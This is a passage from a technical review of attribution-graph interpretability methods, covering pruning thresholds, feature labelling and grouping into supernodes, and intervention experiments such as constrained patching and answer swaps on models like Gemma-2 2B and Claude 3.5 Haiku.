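*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces at most 7,500 features, which is also the default limit in the library of Hanna and colleagues. This cap also affects which nodes are available for pruning. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 75 tokens reaches the cap. Without a cap, a prompt twice as long would have about twice as many features and four times as many possible edges.

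For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph gradually from the output. They estimate which nodes have the most influence, trace the inputs of the top few, update the estimates and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. But the estimates use only the paths found so far. A feature that acts through many weak intermediate features could have considerable total influence and still rank low, because the software never explored the nodes that connect it to the output. Raising the pruning threshold afterwards can't recover connections that the software didn't compute.

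The other choice is how sparse to make the transcoder. A researcher who wants a small graph can train a transcoder with few active features, or train one with many and prune more. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues tested combinations of the two on GPT-2 and compared graphs of the same final size. Combining the two methods gave higher replacement scores than relying on either alone. They estimate that a transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants after pruning. For a graph with 20 features per token, the transcoder should therefore have 100 to 200 active features per token.

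This is also better for anyone who doubts the finished graph, because they can undo pruning by changing a setting, but recovering what a very sparse transcoder missed requires training a new transcoder.

### How much survives a change of threshold

Researchers seldom show the same graph at several pruning thresholds, and few have studied how much the choice of threshold matters. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this most directly, using 50 prompts on Gemma-2 2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh computes one full attribution graph per prompt, prunes it with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, and counts how often each edge survives.

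Parekh compared three pairs of node and edge thresholds: 0.6 and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.98 (the defaults of Ameisen and colleagues), and 0.9 and 0.99. Each pair kept everything that the stricter pairs kept. The strictest pair kept 625 edges, or 2.5% of those kept by the loosest. Parekh's figures imply that the middle pair kept about 6,800 edges and the loosest about 25,000. About 73% of the edges appeared only with the loosest pair.

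Parekh calls edges "noise" if they survive in fewer than half of the settings. That label is too strong, because this comparison shows only that the edges are relatively weak, and R in the earlier example was weak without being noise.

A second analysis used nine pruning settings whose graphs don't simply nest inside one another. One setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges, and another does the opposite. For each two settings compared, Parekh divided the number of edges they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, so two analysts who prune the same graph differently could end up with mostly different edges. But Parekh chose the settings to disagree, and analysts who stay close to the defaults would presumably agree more.

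The strong edges were much more stable. The edges that survived all nine settings made up about 81% of the total absolute edge weight in the full graph for Gemma and 89% for Llama. This is partly because pruning tends to keep edges with more influence, but a claim about one of the strongest edges still depends fairly little on the choice of threshold.

Parekh also tested whether the stable nodes affected the model's output. On 20 prompts, copying the stable nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as copying every node that survived at least one pruning setting. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far, and copying a control group matched for influence moved it only about 5% as far. The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence alone identifies the nodes that matter.

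All the prompts were short factual completions such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia, and Parekh leaves open whether the results extend to larger models or more complex behaviour. The study also compares sets of edges, not the explanations people draw from them. Two graphs that share a third of their edges could both show a route through Texas, and a single suppressor missing from one of two nearly identical graphs could change the explanation. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers given the same graph pruned at 0.7 and at 0.95 would give different reasons for the model's answer.

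### From the pruned graph to the published diagram

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far more than the diagrams in papers. Researchers make those diagrams by selecting from the pruned graph by hand. In circuit-tracer's interface, a user pins the nodes that seem important, and the pinned nodes appear in a separate panel as a smaller graph.

The link that Hanna and colleagues give for their Dallas graph in Gemma-2 2B records the pruning threshold and the pinned nodes. The threshold is 0.6, well below the usual 0.8, and the 26 pinned nodes are 22 features, three input tokens and one output. Their Spanish example about Michael Jordan uses a threshold of 0.7. Publishing these settings is good practice because a reader can open the graph, raise the threshold and look for what the diagram leaves out. A reader who has only the printed picture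 can't tell whether the algorithm removed a missing node or the researchers chose not to pin it.

Ameisen and colleagues did not measure the sufficiency of their diagrams because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but dull parts. That is a fair reason, but it means that the published completeness and replacement scores apply to larger graphs than the diagrams. If a pruned graph of 55 nodes scores 0.70, we can't conclude anything definite about a diagram made from ten of those nodes. The scores also don't distinguish between omitting a dull feature that every addition problem shares and omitting a suppressor that complicates the explanation.

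Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more principled way to choose, which is to compare a family of similar prompts and leave out the features that are active on all of them. For the sum 36 + 59, this would remove the general mathematics features and keep those specific to the two numbers. Someone asking why the model answered 95 and not 85 would lose little, but someone asking why it treated the text as a sum at all would lose the features most likely to explain it.

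## How features are labelled and grouped into supernodes

A transcoder feature is identified only by a number, so people examine it and write a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Each box in a published diagram is usually a supernode, which combines several features that someone decided to treat as one. Labelling and grouping don't change the edges between individual features, but they affect what readers take the model's reason to be, because readers mostly see the labels and boxes.

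### How a person labels a feature

To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues read passages from public datasets on which it was most active and others on which it was only weakly active. They also checked which tokens the feature directly promoted or suppressed and which other features it connected to in the graph. They sometimes started from a label written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

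Features near either end of the network are easiest to label. In early layers, many features activate on one word or a few closely related words. In late layers, many promote particular next tokens, and researchers give these labels of the form "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the tokens they promote directly are usually less informative.

Most of this evidence comes from close to where the feature is active. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a local view can miss, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a next-token prediction was at an earlier position. Transcoder features may differ from neurons in this respect, but they read the same residual stream, so their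 labels probably also miss some distant causes and effects.

### Mistakes in labelling addition

Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their labels for addition features, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted how each feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to every sum and found numerous mistakes in labels based on dataset passages alone.

One feature was initially labelled "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed its activations in the passages. It actually responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only "the sum ends in 5" fits 37 + 58. Features that estimate a sum at different levels of precision were also hard to tell apart. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset.

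The difference between "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" affects the explanation, because one is a step towards the other. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has a pre-activation f that adds a contribution from each, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that read the numbers directly would add a contribution from each and activate when the total passed a threshold. If it activated on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two sums combine the same contributions in a different pairing. It therefore couldn't represent "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step, which features such as "6 + 9" provide. If a "6 + 9" feature were wrongly labelled "the sum ends in 5", the last digit would seem to appear in the graph before the model had worked it out.

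Nobody can list every possible input for a feature related to refusals, so labelling mistakes are harder to find there. Ameisen and colleagues expect these mistakes to be worse, and suspect that labels such as "harmful request" combine features with different roles at different depths. They also say that imperfect labels still let them find significant structure, which is plausible for broad claims. The "6 + 9" mistake doesn't undermine the claim that Haiku works out the last digit separately from the approximate size, though it might undermine a claim about where Haiku works out the last digit.

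### Why one concept becomes several features

Grouping is necessary partly because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad feature. In Haiku, for example, several features promote "during", and each covers only some of the cases.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general feature should cover, so the general feature does not activate on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A graph for a prompt about New York would not contain this feature, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented New York as a US city.

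Graphs built with per-layer transcoders contain more features because the same information is repeated across layers. In many models, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying earlier information or newer information will outweigh it.

Smaller dictionaries have broader features but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand for now, but they think the solution is probably a dictionary with features at several levels of generality. Other researchers have proposed designs of this kind.

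### Grouping by what matters on the prompt

When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different letter cases and contexts. On this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode. On a prompt about capital letters, the differences between the three might matter.

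The researchers group features that activate in similar contexts, have similar direct effects on the output, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

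They then calculate an edge between each pair of groups. For a source group S and a target group T,

edge(S→T) = Σ_t [ext(t) · Σ_s A′(t,s)] / Σ_t ext(t)

where t runs over the members of T and s over the members of S. A′(t,s) is the share of t's input that comes from s, and ext(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. The formula is a weighted average of how much the members of T depend on S, and members that get most of their input from within T count for less.

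Suppose a "Texas" group has two features. The first gets 0.8 of its input from a "Dallas" group and 0.2 from other nodes outside the "Texas" group. The second gets 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.9 from the first "Texas" feature. The shares of their input that come from outside the "Texas" group are 1.0 and 0.1, so the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" has a weight of (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.74. A simple average would give 0.45, which would make "Dallas" look less important only because one "Texas" feature amplifies another.

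Averaging over groups can also make a path appear that no individual features form. Suppose "Dallas" activates one Texas feature that has no effect on the answer, while the word "state" activates a different Texas feature that promotes "Austin". If an analyst groups the two Texas features, the diagram shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The preference for grouping features that promote each other reduces this risk, and readers with access to the interactive graph can check the individual edges.

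### How much freedom the analyst has

How an analyst groups a feature can determine which explanation a graph supports. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2 2B that activates mostly on "Dallas" and more weakly on mentions of Texas and its counties. An edge from this feature to "say Austin" counts as part of the shortcut if the analyst puts the feature in a "Dallas" group, but as the second step of two-step reasoning if the analyst puts it in a "Texas" group.

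A supernode can also include features that respond to several unrelated things. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues build a supernode for Jordan from features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and a feature that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They include such features if the features share something relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable, because the word "synergy" isn't in the prompt and so can't have activated the feature. But the combined supernode doesn't show how much of the answer came from recognising Jordan and how much from recognising a celebrity.

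Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is somewhat subjective and probably loses information. They didn't measure the quality of their groups, so readers have to judge whether each one makes sense. They tested many groups by intervening on them, but changing a whole group at once can't show whether every member belongs in it.

Grouping features by what matters on the prompt is hard to avoid, because the graph is meant to explain that prompt. But an analyst who expects the model to reach its answer in two steps may find groups that fit that expectation. An automated method can apply the same procedure to every graph, although someone still has to design it.

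### Grouping by responses to related prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, revise a method from November 2025 that groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records where each feature is most active in each probe, then uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles:

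- "dictionary" features consistently peak on the same content word
- "say X" features peak on function words such as "is" or "the" and take their name from a content word nearby
- "relationship" features are active across much of the text
- "concept" features peak on several related content words.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The probes help because a single prompt can be misleading about a feature's role. For example, one feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a feature for that word. In the probes, it peaks on function words that come just before "capital", and the program names it "Say (capital)".

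Anyone can inspect the rules, but they still contain human choices. Birardi and Paulo refined the thresholds on trial graphs and did not test how much the groups change when the thresholds change. The English rules also failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

On the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A human-annotated version with 21 features in five groups scored 0.70 and 0.30. Since these versions of the scores give credit only to grouped features, grouping many more features would tend to raise them even if the groups were poor.

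A swap test gives better evidence about the groups' causal role. To change an answer from one state's capital to another's, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for the original state and strongly amplified those for the new one. Using the program's groups, the swap changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states. Human-made groups for Texas did about as well, succeeding for 38, though the program still supplied the groups for the other states because no human-made ones existed.

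They also compared the groups with the same number of random features from the same layers, and with the most influential features in the graph. The table shows the percentage of swaps in which the generated text contained the start of the new answer.

| Task | Groups, default setting | Groups, best setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 31.5 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
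| Authors of books | 5.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 23.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First names of painters | 3.3 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The "best setting" column counts a swap as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of the strengths tried. The random sets had a similar search over strengths but only three attempts each. This favours the groups, but not by enough to explain the gap for capitals or books. The evidence for painters is much weaker.

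In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, while a shift to a particular new answer is stronger evidence. The test can also expose bad labels. When Birardi and Paulo amplified groups labelled as the company Oculus, the model promoted "Rift", the company's product, instead of the founder's name.

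Successful swaps show that features labelled with a concept can push the model towards it, but not that they had the same effect at their normal strength on the original prompt. Because the test can change several groups together, it also doesn't establish that the boundaries between them are right.

### Grouping by causes and effects

ADAG, the method of Arora and colleagues, uses "attribution profiles" to group MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It doesn't rely on top-activating passages or directly promoted tokens. Each neuron has a profile for each prompt, which lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

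The program compares every pair of neurons. If a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their score on a prompt is

2ab / (a + b)

To group neurons, a program scores how similar each pair is. The score is the harmonic mean of a, the similarity in what the two neurons respond to, and b, the similarity in their effects on the output. A pair with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 scores 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, b is negative and the score is zero. The program averages each pair's scores over the prompts where both neurons appear, then uses these averages to cluster the neurons. A researcher still has to choose the number of clusters.

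When ADAG grouped neurons into 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, almost no pairs in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a standard clustering method, 10.3% of same-cluster pairs did. Arora and colleagues also report a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are tight and well separated. ADAG scored 0.19 and k-means 0.02, so even ADAG's clusters are not sharply separated. Both measures use the same profiles as the clustering, so they show how coherent the groups are by ADAG's own standard, not whether a person would choose them.

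To test descriptions separately from grouping, Arora and colleagues took eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model each described what activated the groups and what they promoted. Another model predicted the groups' profiles from these descriptions, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with the true profiles. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.779 with the expert's descriptions and 0.774 with the language model's. For outputs, it was 0.648 and 0.812. The language model's advantage on outputs is hard to interpret because its result was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by this same score.

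Interventions supported some of the automatic labels. On the Dallas question, switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the most likely answer from "Austin" to "Texas", as we would expect if the label were accurate.

A cluster's label can fail to predict the effect of changing the cluster's activation. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt about leftover pills that got harmful medical advice in 28% of replies. Switching off a cluster called "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its name suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate from 28% to 0%, and doubling that cluster's activation raised it to 38%, the opposite of what its name suggests. One possible explanation is that the profiles trace effects on the first token of the reply, while the experiment measured whether the whole reply was harmful.

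### Grouping by descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, describes each feature from five top-activating passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a graph with about 585 features costs around 60 cents. They cite an estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

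The results were compared with human-made groups on 15 attribution graphs of Gemma-2 2B. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten passages activated the group's features.

| Groups | Average features grouped | Feature found | Passages found |
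|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, from the top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, from all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

Human-made and automatic groups are both far more coherent than random ones. The automatic groups do better at finding features, but they have an advantage because the method forms groups from the same sort of descriptions that the test uses. A person may group features for a reason that their descriptions don't mention, such as their edges or a first letter that matters only on this prompt. The "synergy" feature would probably lower the score of the person who put it in the Jordan group.

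The wrong options in the tests also came from ungrouped features. When the program processes every feature, most of the ungrouped ones are those it classified as irrelevant, which makes the wrong options easier to rule out. This may explain part of the rise from 80.8% to 93.4%.

None of these scores measures agreement with people, and Patel and colleagues don't report how often the program and a person put the same features together, or how often two people would. On a prompt asking for the season after spring, the program formed a group called "say summer", while the human annotation had broader groups for seasons and times of year. Both groupings could be coherent, but only the program's label contains the answer.

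The program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. GPT-5 mini is also given the question and Gemma's likely answers, and can presumably identify the state Dallas is in, so its groups could reflect the expected reasoning rather than the features. To guard against this, it is instructed to take group names from the feature descriptions. Interventions provide a further check. Suppressing the intermediate groups generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them generally made it more likely.

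The instructions also tell GPT-5 mini to remove groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. Removing them makes the graph easier to read but could discard a feature that affected the answer in an unexpected way.

When Patel and colleagues applied the program to about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, such as carrying or estimating the size of the sum. Most named digits or other tokens in the problem. Some of the difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku may come from the models themselves, because Gemma-2 2B writes its answers one digit at a time. Although few names described a mechanism, the language model found the right feature 87% of the time on a sample of 20 of these graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and a coherent group need not show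 how the model reached the answer.

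## What intervention experiments confirm

Researchers test a graph by intervening on the original model, because a graph with coherent groups and sensible labels can still describe steps that the model doesn't take. The test uses features from the transcoder, but the original model produces the answer. If the transcoder misrepresents the computation, some of the effects it predicts should therefore fail to appear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this keeps the test partly independent of the replacement model. The independence is only partial because some of the predicted effects would appear however the original model worked.

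### Constrained and iterative patching

The original model contains no transcoder features, so researchers change a feature by changing the MLP outputs that it helps to reconstruct. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and they have to decide which of these to change. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
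2. Choose a feature, a multiplier M and a range of layers. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. Calculate a new MLP output for each layer in the range, with the feature's contribution multiplied by M.
4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in that range held at their new values. After the range, the MLPs compute as usual, but attention patterns stay as recorded.

For a feature with activation a and decoder vector d(ℓ) for layer ℓ, step 3 amounts to

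new output(ℓ) = original output(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

A multiplier of M = 0 removes the feature, and M = −1 reverses its contribution. If a = 2.0 and M = −1, the patch adds −4.0 · d(ℓ) at every layer in the range.

Adding the decoder vectors to the residual stream layer by layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output depends on layer 2's in the original model, then layer 3 changes once because its input has changed and again because of the added vector. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating all the new outputs in advance.

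Constrained patching also blocks knock-on effects within the patched range of layers. If a patch covers layers 1 to 5 and changes a feature at layer 3, the change can't spread through the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, because the patch has already fixed them. Iterative patching recalculates the features in the range after each change, so a change at layer 1 can spread to features at layer 2 and then to later ones. This captures more of a feature's effect, at least as the replacement model represents it, but errors build up through the repeated encoding and decoding, and the change is less precise. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges.

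### Suppressing groups on the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and the features that depend on it, such as "say Austin", but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. These results match the two branches of the graph, one for the state and one for the kind of answer.

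The model's answers changed in the same way. With "Dallas" suppressed, Haiku named other state capitals, as if it had lost the information about which state was meant but not about what kind of answer to give. With "say a capital" suppressed, it gave completions that weren't capitals.

The two-step route and the shortcut both start at "Dallas", so suppressing "Dallas" could weaken "say Austin" through either one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of the answer came through Texas. To test the second step, researchers have to change the "Texas" features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

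### Effects that have to appear

In the earlier toy example, "Dallas" adds 3.0 to the pre-activation of "Texas" and a "state" feature adds 1.0. Reversing "Dallas" changes its contribution to −3.0, so the pre-activation falls to −2.0 and "Texas" switches off. If "Texas" reads the stream within the patched layers, this result follows from arithmetic alone. The patch has fixed the MLP outputs that "Texas" reads, so the original model's MLPs cannot produce a result that contradicts the graph.

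If a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting token X, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing A gives the effect on B "for free". The informative results are the effects on C and on the token. Even then, the experiment tests the graph only if C reads the residual stream after the intervention layer, where the original model's MLPs compute on the changed input.

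According to Lindsey and colleagues, the graph's predictions can fail after the intervention layer because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect doesn't exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, since an output is simple to interpret and the patching method doesn't force it to match the prediction.

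The fall in "Texas" may confirm very little, depending on which layers the patch covered. The stability of "say a capital" may also confirm little, because the patch can't change a feature in those layers if the graph has no edge to it from "Dallas". The switch from "Austin" to other state capitals is better evidence.

For the prompt 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a first number ending in 6. This suppressed the features that compute the last digit but left those for the approximate size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph would lead us to expect. The last digit would be 8 if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such explanations of specific digits "with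 a grain of salt". The experiments support the view that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size separately, but not this account of which digits it added.

### How strongly researchers push the features

Researchers usually change a whole supernode at once because a single feature rarely has much effect. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found the same in Gemma-2 2B. They edited the model's weights to change its answer to a factual question, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and noted which features appeared in or disappeared from the graph. They then patched those features in the unedited model. Patching single features had little effect, but patching the top 5% together lowered the old answer's logit by about 42 and raised the new answer's logit by 10.0. Patching the same number of features ranked by influence lowered the old answer's logit by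 41 and raised the new answer's by 5.9.

These are very large changes. A gap of 10 logits already makes one token about 22,000 times as likely as another, so the patches probably pushed the model far outside its normal range.

The second choice is the multiplier. Ameisen and colleagues describe theirs as ad hoc, and they often need negative multiples because setting a feature to zero is not enough to change the output. When the 18-layer model completes an acronym with "DAG", reversing the group "say _A", which promotes an A as the second letter, has only a minor effect on the answer, while a multiplier of −5 has a larger one. They explain the minor effect by noting that this group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" acts on the answer indirectly through another group.

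More generally, they suspect that the features have the roles shown in the graph but that the experiments capture those roles incompletely. This is plausible, because error nodes or features outside the group may carry part of the same concept, and a patch that ends at one layer misses whatever the feature writes to later ones. But a large multiplier can also make an unimportant feature seem important. Removing a feature subtracts its normal contribution once, while a multiplier of −1 subtracts it twice and −5 subtracts it six times. We can't correct for this by dividing the result by six, because later features may switch on or off as the multiplier changes.

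A researcher can remove an activation by replacing it with zero, with its average or with its value on another input. *FlyHack* (2026) treats these as different causal questions. In its tests on a vision model with wiring constrained by a map of real neurons, attribution methods ranked the important connections highly under all three versions of removal, but each method's effect sizes were meaningful only for the version it was built for.

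Researchers also have to choose the layer where the patch ends. For each group in the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range with the largest effect on the output. Searching for the range makes sense because the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups at layer 13 and beyond, and a patch that covered those layers would block the effects it was meant to test. But the largest of several measurements tends to overstate the typical effect. A fair comparison uses the same search for the control features, as Friedman and Song did when they measured every set at its own best multiplier and end layer.

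Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before they measure an intervention's effects, so they can't rename a feature to suit the result, although searching over multipliers and layers still leaves them some freedom. Dunefsky and colleagues went further in nine blind case studies on GPT2-small. They picked features at random and worked out from the circuits alone what each responded to, without seeing any text that activated it. Someone who has already seen the text might look only for circuits that fit it, or ignore those that don't, and so overrate the method.

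In ten experiments on their image model, Mazur and colleagues had annotators compare an original picture with an altered one and choose from a fixed set of answers, without knowing which intervention had produced the altered one. Mazur and colleagues also report that they inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept any graph that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded.

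### Tests across whole graphs

Case studies test a few edges that researchers found interesting. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

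They also tested effects between features by removing one feature, recording how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value, and comparing that change with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank everything in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

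This is good evidence that the graphs broadly rank effects correctly, but the test had three limitations. It used absolute values, so a feature that rose when the graph predicted a fall still counted as agreement. It compared rankings, so the predicted sizes of the effects could all be wrong. And each patch covered three layers, starting with the one where the removed feature reads the residual stream, so some of the agreement was guaranteed.

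Mazur and colleagues ran a related test without that guarantee. For each of 86 graphs of the image model FLUX.1[schnell], they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others. They subtracted one feature's contribution from a single MLP output at one position, let the rest of the original model run freely, and measured the other 29. The average correlation was 0.68 for graphs of features in the image half of the model and 0.55 for the text half. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

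The result for the image half suggests that the 0.72 did not come mainly from the patching method, although the models and transcoders differ. Predicted influence agreed better with measured effects when the effects were strong. Among pairs with similar predicted influence, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more. Mazur and colleagues also note that the 86 graphs come from their case studies and aren't an independent sample.

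### Predictions get worse over later layers

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, then compared how the two residual streams responded. They either changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector, or added a random direction. They consider the first the most realistic.

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the responses. If the error is measured relative to the size of the original model's response, this difference in direction alone produces an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In that case, nearly all of the error at this layer comes from the difference in direction rather than size.

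Both measures got worse over later layers. The directions remained correlated, but the sizes diverged severely. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest transcoders. The test froze attention in both models throughout, so it excluded any disagreement that attention might have caused.

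These results seem at odds with the success of the case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. This is probably partly because the case studies are a weaker test. They check whether one group of features raises or lowers another, usually at the layer with the largest effect, and a prediction can get the direction right while being far off on the size. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level". They write that ideally they would be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

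Independent evidence is scarce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, found no standalone audits of how faithful cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs are, comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders. It suggests testing whether a graph predicts the effects of interventions better than descriptions of the individual features do. The comparison would be useful because someone who reads only the labels "Texas" and "say Austin" could also guess that suppressing one lowers the other.

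### Experiments that leave attention free

Freezing attention makes an experiment match the graph more closely and the original model less closely. In the refusal case described earlier, the same suppression prevented the refusal when attention could respond, but changed only its wording when attention was frozen. An effect confirmed with frozen attention may therefore be only part of what the feature does, or may disappear once attention adjusts.

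Mazur and colleagues did not freeze attention in their single-feature test, and neither did Birardi and Paulo in the 44,596 interventions they ran on Gemma-2 2B to swap one answer for another. They argue that success without frozen attention is stronger evidence, because freezing attention forces some direct effects to appear.

However, they used very strong interventions. The default multiplier for the new answer's features was 20, and when a swap failed, the program searched for a better multiplier. They added the scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at later layers, which is similar to an approach that Ameisen and colleagues warn can count an effect twice.

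The experiments also show that a feature's influence is a poor guide to whether it can produce a particular new answer. In the swaps to Austin, the labelled groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states, while sets of the most influential features succeeded for at most 6, even with nearly three times as much influence. High influence may still predict that removing a feature will disturb the output.

### Why necessity is hard to show

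A feature is necessary for an answer if the model would not have given that answer without it. Removing the feature is one way to test this, but the result is harder to interpret when the model has other routes to the same answer. Suppose the "Texas" feature adds 6 to the logit for "Austin", a separate shortcut adds another 6, and the best alternative has a logit of 5. If nothing else changes, removing "Texas" still leaves "Austin" ahead, 6 to 5, so the feature contributed to the answer but wasn't necessary for it.

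| Experiment | From "Texas" | From the shortcut | Logit for "Austin" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 6 | 12 | Austin |
| "Texas" removed | 0 | 6 | 6 | Austin |
| "Texas" reversed | −6 | 6 | 0 | the alternative |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | the alternative |

"Texas" supplied half of the support for the answer but wasn't necessary for it. Removing it therefore leaves the answer unchanged, but reversing it changes the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used negative multiples of the features' activations on the Dallas prompt, so their results show that the features affect the answer, but not that the answer depended on them. Measuring the logit as well as the answer and removing both routes together would help test whether it did.

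Parallel routes are common in published graphs. When a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one route comes from the words about sport and another from the name. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other route. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) notes that alternative causal paths also complicated pre-transcoder intervention studies of how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence.

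Models can also compensate for a change, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose "Texas" contributes 6 to the logit for "Austin". If removing "Texas" activates a feature that was inactive on the prompt, and that feature adds 4, the logit falls by only 2. The graph can't predict this because it has no node for the inactive feature. Ameisen and colleagues considered this possibility when they compared influence with the effects of removal, and they found few pairs of features with large influence and no effect. Complete compensation therefore seems uncommon in those graphs, at least between features. Partial compensation could still explain why some effects are weaker than the graph predicts.

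### What a test of sufficiency would add

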